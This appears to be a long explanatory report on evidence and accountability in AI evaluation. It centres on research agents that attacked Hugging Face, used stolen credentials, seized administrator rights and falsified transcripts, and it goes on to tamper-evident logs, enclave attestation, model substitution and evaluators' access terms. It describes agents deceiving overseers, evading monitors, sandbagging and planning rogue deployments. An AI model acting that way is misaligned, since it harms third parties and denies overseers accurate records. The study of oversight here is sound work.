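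The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering, since a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They thought it unlikely because the gap between crude tests and tampering that hides itself is large, and they would have expected to see some attempts in between. This argument is sensible for the period they studied but weaker for the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and might have gained new ways to alter old records. The investigators had no transcripts from that week.

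### What a sample of 30 would have shown

Most evaluators never see 1,300 transcripts. Suppose that an evaluator gets 30, drawn at random from a large set in which 7% are falsified. The chance that the sample includes at least one falsified transcript is

$$1 - 0.93^{30} \approx 0.89$$

or about 89%. The evaluator still has to notice it. If a reader recognises only 30% of falsifications, each transcript gives a 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021 chance of a discovery, and the chance of catching at least one falls to

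$$1 - 0.979^{30} \approx 0.47$$

| Falsifications the reader recognises | Chance of catching at least one in 30 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 42 |
| 30% | 47% | 142 |
| 10% | 19% | 427 |

These figures don't hold if the audited party picks the sample, because a dishonest company could leave out every falsified transcript. An honest company might do much the same by accident, for instance by choosing the transcripts that best illustrate the attack. The investigators' first search for deception covered between 10 and 30 transcripts. An OpenAI researcher had flagged some of these as important, and the rest were a random sample from a set that OpenAI had selected, so the formula can't be used to calculate how likely that search was to succeed.

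The table's figures also hold only if a reader is equally likely to recognise every falsification. If some kinds are obvious and others invisible, a larger sample will reveal only more of the obvious ones. The 7% counts only the falsified transcripts that one search found. If that search found just 30% of all the falsified transcripts, the total would be about 320, or a quarter of the set. Nothing the investigators describe suggests a number that high, but they had no independent list of falsifications to test the search against.

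### Who chose the transcripts

OpenAI assembled every batch of transcripts the investigators received. On their first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, they began with about 80 transcripts and got about 200 others when they asked for more. OpenAI later said it had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the material was.

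On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, but invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had built the existing batches.

During that second visit, the investigators measured what was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back again.

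For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. It returned all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This time the investigators linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set, although for six of the 99 they could not find the action that had produced the message. If the set had covered the writers of only 95% of the messages, the chance of a result at least this good would have been about 4%. Their conclusion that the set covers well over 95% therefore looks fair.

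A company would find it hard to cheat on this test. If OpenAI had held back a transcript, that agent's messages would have stayed on the board with no known writer. To hide the omission, someone would have had to remove the messages too, and probably the replies to them. But the transcripts and the board's messages both came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

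Hugging Face had also investigated the attack, so there was a record of it that OpenAI did not control, from a company with no reason to protect its attacker. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI's staff later found among the agents' files. Hugging Face's records could not show what the agents had written to one another or why.

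If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, or even after the second visit, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned falsified transcripts. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage of some project, as they had assumed.

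### Gaps and reconstructed times

Most of the 1,300 transcripts are missing a small part of what the agent did. Some stop too early. In others, the agent's computer was reset to an earlier state, which wiped the recent part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it, but not the messages it had posted. Two of the 100 traced messages came from an agent that later saw them on the board and reasoned that it could not remember sending them. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

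For that estimate, the investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. They decided this was too high and settled on 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons to protect its intellectual property. The lower figure therefore rests on undisclosed evidence, though this is fairly harmless because the message tracing gives a similar answer by a different method.

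OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. In the transcripts, agents sometimes try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and they had little reason to do so. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, and none for individual actions. To work out who had influenced whom, the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking its computer's date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up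 the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

Known times tend to cluster, so the test is most informative about the stretches where the method works best. One falsification seemed to predate the message board. The investigators think the estimated time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not a falsification.

### The terms of access

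On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material came from the final week of that period.

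The agreement excluded the agents' earlier message boards, dating back to May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

In effect, the outsiders examined the agents' conduct but not the company's. OpenAI does disclose some awkward facts about itself. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the store with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but apart from advisers it had hired, such as the security firm CrowdStrike,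 no outsider has confirmed that the account is complete.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's recent view that a thorough investigation of this kind would let investigators run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and the interviews, but they had no access to the training data and could not run the research model behind 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a prudent way to treat a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test an explanation by changing the conditions and watching what the model did.

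The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the published version, where the rest are paraphrased. It also removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state on the front page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

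### An analyst that had taken part

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, do most of the reading. Copies of it searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, picked out examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran out of time to read and use much of the output from at least three of the twelve searches. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

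Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One copy of the model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues were more worried that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

In the clearest case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a bland label about diagnostics. The investigators call GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of this substantially misleading, as it did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They asked a second copy of the model to review the episode. It replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had got approval from the other agents on the message board.

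Asking a second copy was a weak check because both copies shared whatever leanings the model has, and they erred in the same direction. Extra witnesses around one leaking air-pump were a weak check for the same reason. A model from another company would probably have made different mistakes. Readers on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had ruled that out, and the published report does not include an answer.

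The investigators saw no sign that either copy had lied, but they say their method would not have been robust if the model had set out to deceive them. This makes some of their findings less reassuring. For example, they report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but that conclusion depends heavily on searches by a model they suspected of being too charitable. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which provides some support, but they were not independent either.

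The evidence for the falsified entries is stronger. Once the model had identified a command and a reply that did not match, a person could read the two lines and see the problem. Claims that can be checked this way are fairly trustworthy even when the analyst is unreliable. A claim that something is absent from 1,300 transcripts depends much more on the analyst, because checking it means rereading them all.

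### Whether the report was independent

Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the people who carried it out. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, one reader said the investigation wasn't independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could remove text and could decline to invite the same people next time. The reader thought OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air crashes. Another commenter thought the team was far too small and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

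OpenAI said it made many of its redactions to protect intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, does not accept that this prevents outside access. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have secrets to protect.

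The authors concede part of the critics' case. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. They also argue that bringing researchers in while OpenAI was still working out what had happened was valuable, and they call the exercise an "excellent precedent". Other commenters agreed at least that it was much better than having only the company's account.

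The report's contents give some reason to agree with the authors about its value. An investigator under OpenAI's control would have been unlikely to disclose that the company's first selection covered about 30% of the activity, or to publish a long list of reasons to doubt the analysis. The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues argue that the agents already had the flags and were trying to understand the scorer.

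Their report also included some of the evidence. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for containing almost none of the models' own reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

None of this answers the objection about control. The good outcome depended on OpenAI choosing to extend the visits, and an investigation on the same terms with less cooperative hosts could produce a much worse report. It is fair to say that the authors reached their conclusions independently, but their working conditions were not independent of OpenAI.

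### Did the falsifications reach the real logs?

The two reports published on 26 August appear to conflict on whether falsified records reached graders. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained outputs that agents had altered, and they guess that a real scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript.

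Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents never altered. OpenAI could then compare the two records and list every falsification exactly, which would be much better than searching for them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI may instead have meant only that no agent changed an entry after the system had logged it. The investigators found no successful case of that either. On this reading, the log accurately recorded a false reply, and a digital signature added at logging would have certified the false reply. OpenAI's sentence would then be defensible, but a reader who saw only that sentence would think the transcripts were sound.

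The investigators could not have resolved this, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI was better placed to do so, because it had received a draft with the new findings on 19 August and was still sending back edits on the 24th. In October METR urged companies to treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

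## Signed and hardware-attested records: what they can prove

The falsified transcripts of July 2026 are a reason both to rely less on records and to build better ones. Witnesses are scarce and need permission to enter, and even those close to the event can be fooled into honestly reporting a trick as real, as Mary Toft's doctors were. Anyone can check a cryptographic signature in a fraction of a second, even years later, without asking the company for anything. If records were hard enough to forge, it would matter much less who the evaluator was.

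### A log with three entries

Suppose a developer sends a model three harmful requests and logs the results as "refused", "helped" and "refused". In a hash-chained log, a program calculates each entry's code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. In this toy version, the program multiplies the previous code by 37, adds the values of the letters in the new entry (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous code, so the program starts from 0 and gets 78. For the second entry, the sum is 78 × 37 + 50 = 2,936, so the code is 936.

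| Entry | Original log | Code | Altered log | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | REFUSED | 078 | REFUSED | 078 |
| 2 | HELPED | 936 | REFUSED | 964 |
| 3 | REFUSED | 710 | REFUSED | 746 |

If someone changes the second entry to REFUSED without changing the codes, the text no longer produces 936. If they correct that code to 964, the third entry's code becomes wrong even though its text hasn't changed, so they have to recalculate every later code to hide the change. Real logs use hashes, like those courts accept for copied files, because the toy version gives anagrams the same code.

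The chain alone does not stop a forger who recalculates all of it, so the logging program also signs the latest code with a private key. A forger can calculate 746 without the key but cannot sign it. Signing does not stop someone with the key from rewriting the log from the first entry, and the new log will pass every check. An outside evaluator can guard against this by collecting the latest code regularly. If the evaluator received 710 on the day of the test, a log that later ends in 746 must be a different one, whoever signed it. The evaluator would also notice if the developer dropped the third entry, because the log would then end in 936.

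The system under test must not be able to reach the signing key. An AI agent that gains administrator rights on the computer where the logging program runs could copy the key or have the program sign false entries. Putting the logger on a separate machine is safer. That machine passes the agent's commands to the computer where they run and records each command and reply. The logger also has to receive the real reply, or it will sign a false one.

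### A test inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that in principle even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for evaluating AI models inside an enclave. The method suits cases where the developer will not hand over its model and the auditor will not hand over its test questions.

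1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. The hardware measures this software by calculating its hash. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs the measurement and the public key with a secret key that belongs to the hardware's maker.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurement with the published software. If both match, they know which program is running.
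3. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor does the same with the questions and the program that asks them.
4. The enclave decrypts the model and the test, calculates a hash of each and runs the test. It does this in a further sealed compartment, so that neither the model nor the auditor's program can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
5. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

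The developer can then serve the model to customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the attestation. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclaves had little memory and no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the team used a compressed version of the model, which stores each number less precisely. For comparison, they ran the same compressed version on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

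| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. By the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but its prices give that ratio for the ordinary processor.

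Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar model on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with a built-in enclave mode. With 64 requests at once, the model produced 943 tokens per second in enclave mode and 971 without it, a slowdown of under 3%. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. They also say that the largest models will not fit on one chip, and that the enclave mode did not yet work across several chips.

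An enclave can attest that a compressed model was derived from the full one, and the paper suggests that developers could use this to show that an audit of the compressed model is a valid approximation. But the attestation proves only the compressed model's origin. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower than the full model's, and although other settings account for some of the gap, a reader would want evidence that the two models behave alike on the relevant test.

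Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. Simmons combined authentication channels in his treaty sensors for much the same reason. But the model and the questions are only as safe as the weakest enclave that holds them, so each additional maker adds another way for them to leak.

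### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip maker. It lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation has a certain result without revealing the private numbers used in it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer publishes the model's design, the test material, the claimed result and a commitment to the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The commitment hides the weights and prevents the developer from changing them later. The proof shows that the committed weights produce the claimed result.

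Such proofs are practical at all partly because checking a calculation can be much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes about a billion multiplications. The auditor could instead pick a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and check whether

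$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong, a random *r* will almost certainly reveal it. A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptography so that the auditor can be sure of the answer to checks like this one without seeing the tables.

The developer does far more work than the auditor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4. At that rate, a 500-question multiple-choice test with one run per question would take about 54 hours to prove. Long answers take much longer to prove, because the model has to run again for every token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and the leading models are far larger.

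Researchers are trying to make verification faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a spot check in which the developer commits to every intermediate number in a run and then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the developer must also reveal the weights on that path, and a check of one path can miss an error on another.

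### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

An attestation links a score to one particular file, but customers may be using a different one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, and promoted its high ranking on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in small print that it had submitted an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, which was not available to the public.

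The votes were real, and if LMArena had signed every one of them, the signatures would have matched. But nothing linked the ranked model to the released one. With a published hash of the ranked model, anyone could have checked whether it matched the hash of the downloaded file.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to tighten the rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena then also ranked the released version, which came in below several older competitors, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

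Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). LMArena let a few large companies test privately and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their motives do not affect the arithmetic. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

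Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. A public log of attestations would help, but only for tests run inside the enclave. A developer could run 27 variants through a similar test on its own computers and submit only the best one for audit. The log would accurately and completely record the enclave's work, but it would omit the other 26 variants.

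### Checking which model answers

Llama 4 had a public file to compare with, but most leading models are closed. Customers reach them through an API, which takes requests and returns text. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers have a reason to swap versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not sell best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

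In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such links at nine developers. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one in its safety documents. Only Anthropic named an exact version that outsiders could request, but some of its published figures came from other internal versions. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted or could discourage benchmarking.

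Better identification of model versions is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request, unless an enclave attests to which version is running. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the safety filters or to the hidden instructions a company adds before each request.

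Without the provider's help, an auditor can examine only the model's answers. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting a substituted model and found that a provider could defeat most of them. Programs trained to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test did better on some large models, but stopped working when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

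*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test, does considerably better. The auditor sends 200 requests and uses its own copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. The score for an answer is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the claimed model finds token *t*, $H_t$ is how surprising it expects its own choice to be at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. If the tokens in an answer add up to 130 units of surprise when the model expected 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the answer scores 3.

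Honest providers change the text too, for instance by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. This tends to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model adds a few very surprising answers. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that best centres the 200 scores, counts the answers that still score above 3, and compares that count with the counts honest settings produce.

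The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than 16 cents in API charges. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model unless the developer shares them. *CertClaim* (2026), which deals with coding agents, found that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers or miss models derived from the claimed one.

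*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of model substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They fingerprinted 24 models at three of the resellers by comparing their answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash was right 84% of the time, while the resellers' versions were right about 37% of the time. The researchers note that this kind of fingerprint is evidence of substitution rather than proof. Because the results concern unofficial resellers, they are little guide to how often developers swap their own models.

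Even if an auditor could prove that the right model had taken the test and that the log was complete, the test could still be a poor one. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examined eleven benchmarks, and none of them scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it. A signature also cannot show that the model tried. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of hacking skills, the enclave will correctly attest to the low score. Some models write in their answers that they seem to be in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't noticed.

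### Physical access to the hardware

Attestations also depend on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that researchers published in October 2025. It works against the latest Intel and AMD enclaves if the attacker has physical access to the machine and controls its operating system. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestations, because they rely on enclaves in the main processor. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

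Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and did not promise a fix. AMD took the same position and planned no fix. Wombatech (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent.

That exclusion may be reasonable for a business that rents computers from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers, but it is much less so in an AI audit, where the people with access to the machine may work for the audited party. Four months before TEE.fail appeared, Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers. The attack targeted Intel and AMD hardware rather than the Amazon system in their prototype, but they had named Intel and AMD enclaves as alternatives.

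An auditor could insist on running the test in a building the developer does not control, but someone would then have to vouch for the building.

### The root-key ceremonies

The people who run the internet's Domain Name System have dealt with a similar problem since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. A key higher up signs each signing key, and the chain ends in a single root key. Anyone who secretly copied the root key's private half could forge answers that pass those checks. ICANN, the non-profit responsible for the root key, normally uses it only four times a year, at ceremonies in guarded rooms in California and Virginia.

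The root key is stored in hardware that should erase it if someone tampers with the case. The hardware is kept in one safe, and the smartcards that switch it on are kept in locked boxes in another. For each site, seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, none of whom work for ICANN, hold the keys to the boxes. At least three of them must take part, and ICANN's staff control the safes, so neither group can use the root key alone.

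At the ceremony, a staff member works through a published script line by line while the others watch, and ICANN streams the event online. The main task is to sign the keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the system, will use over the next few months. Before the signing, someone reads out the hash of Verisign's request as a string of words, and a Verisign representative confirms that it matches. This guards against signing the wrong file, which can happen in any signing system even when the key is perfectly secure.

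The volunteers cannot see inside the hardware, so they rely on its maker as everyone else does. They can vouch for who opened the safe, whether the staff followed the script and whether the hash matched, all of which are much easier to witness than the safety of an AI model. Boyle's witnesses had to judge whether the mercury had dropped, and Hobbes could still dispute what that meant, but people have little room to disagree about whether two strings of words are the same. A few hours of witnessing then support an enormous number of automatic checks that nobody watches. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could create the signing key for a test log in the same way, with each holding a part that the other needs.

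In April 2020 the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some of them mailed their box keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes. ICANN signed enough material for nine months instead of three. The volunteers, whose job was to check ICANN, followed the ceremony on a video link that ICANN ran.

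## Evaluators inside AI companies: what access they get and what they may publish

Unlike ICANN, which streams its ceremonies publicly, AI companies let almost nobody watch them work. Outside evaluators sign an agreement about what they may see and publish before they get access. In October 2025, OpenAI's standard agreement gave the company the final say over publication. A year later, evaluators had more freedom to report their conclusions, but companies still decided who got access and how much of the evidence could be made public.

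### Approval in writing

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, its researchers trained a version to be dangerous. They were testing whether a malicious user could push the model past the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods but did not repeat the experiments. It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

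METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. In the partly addressed recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI first answered that it uses a holistic process and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share.

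METR published its account on 23 October 2025, after OpenAI had approved it and asked for one material change. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft in its discussion of the thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR cut the comparison and disclosed the cut in a footnote. METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same, but the cut concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met, so readers lost evidence where it would have been most useful to them.

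That August, OpenAI had reviewed METR's GPT-5 report in the same way. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He too wrote that the removals did not affect the conclusions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt requires assessors to submit publications to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor would have needed permission to disclose them. A third, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish, without approval,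 results from models already on general release, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. METR takes no money for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to and free use of their models.

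### A pilot with four companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model or models it had in house and to the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

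METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the situation to get substantially worse within months.

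No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and then made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. This was a large change from the gpt-oss review, where OpenAI could have stopped publication.

The same report acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot at any time before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell anyone. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have a serious problem, and two of those three leave quietly. The report would cover eight companies and find a serious problem at one of them, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%. METR's report covers four companies, and under these terms an outsider cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

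Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this a subjective judgement. Companies removed some colourful details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. METR's statement that no important information is missing therefore means only that METR thought the omissions were minor.

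METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful writer might well drop such claims anyway, but the admission is uncomfortable because METR's stated reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It doesn't say whether flattering claims had to pass the same test. To protect those relationships, METR was also slow to challenge redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. Someone deciding which company to trust or regulate would have wanted those comparisons.

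METR stands by its conclusions, and is candid enough that readers can give them slightly less weight. One reader commented under the online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### The case for moving in

In the pilot, the companies chose and delivered most of the information METR received about their internal work. An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a time and can look for information directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only a finished model shortly before release is not enough.

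A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors every agent and how staff respond to alerts, which an evaluator can't determine by questioning the model. A model may also detect a test and behave well until it ends. An evaluator who can read records of the model's ordinary work has better evidence, because the model had less reason to suspect a test.

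Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. That seems right, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

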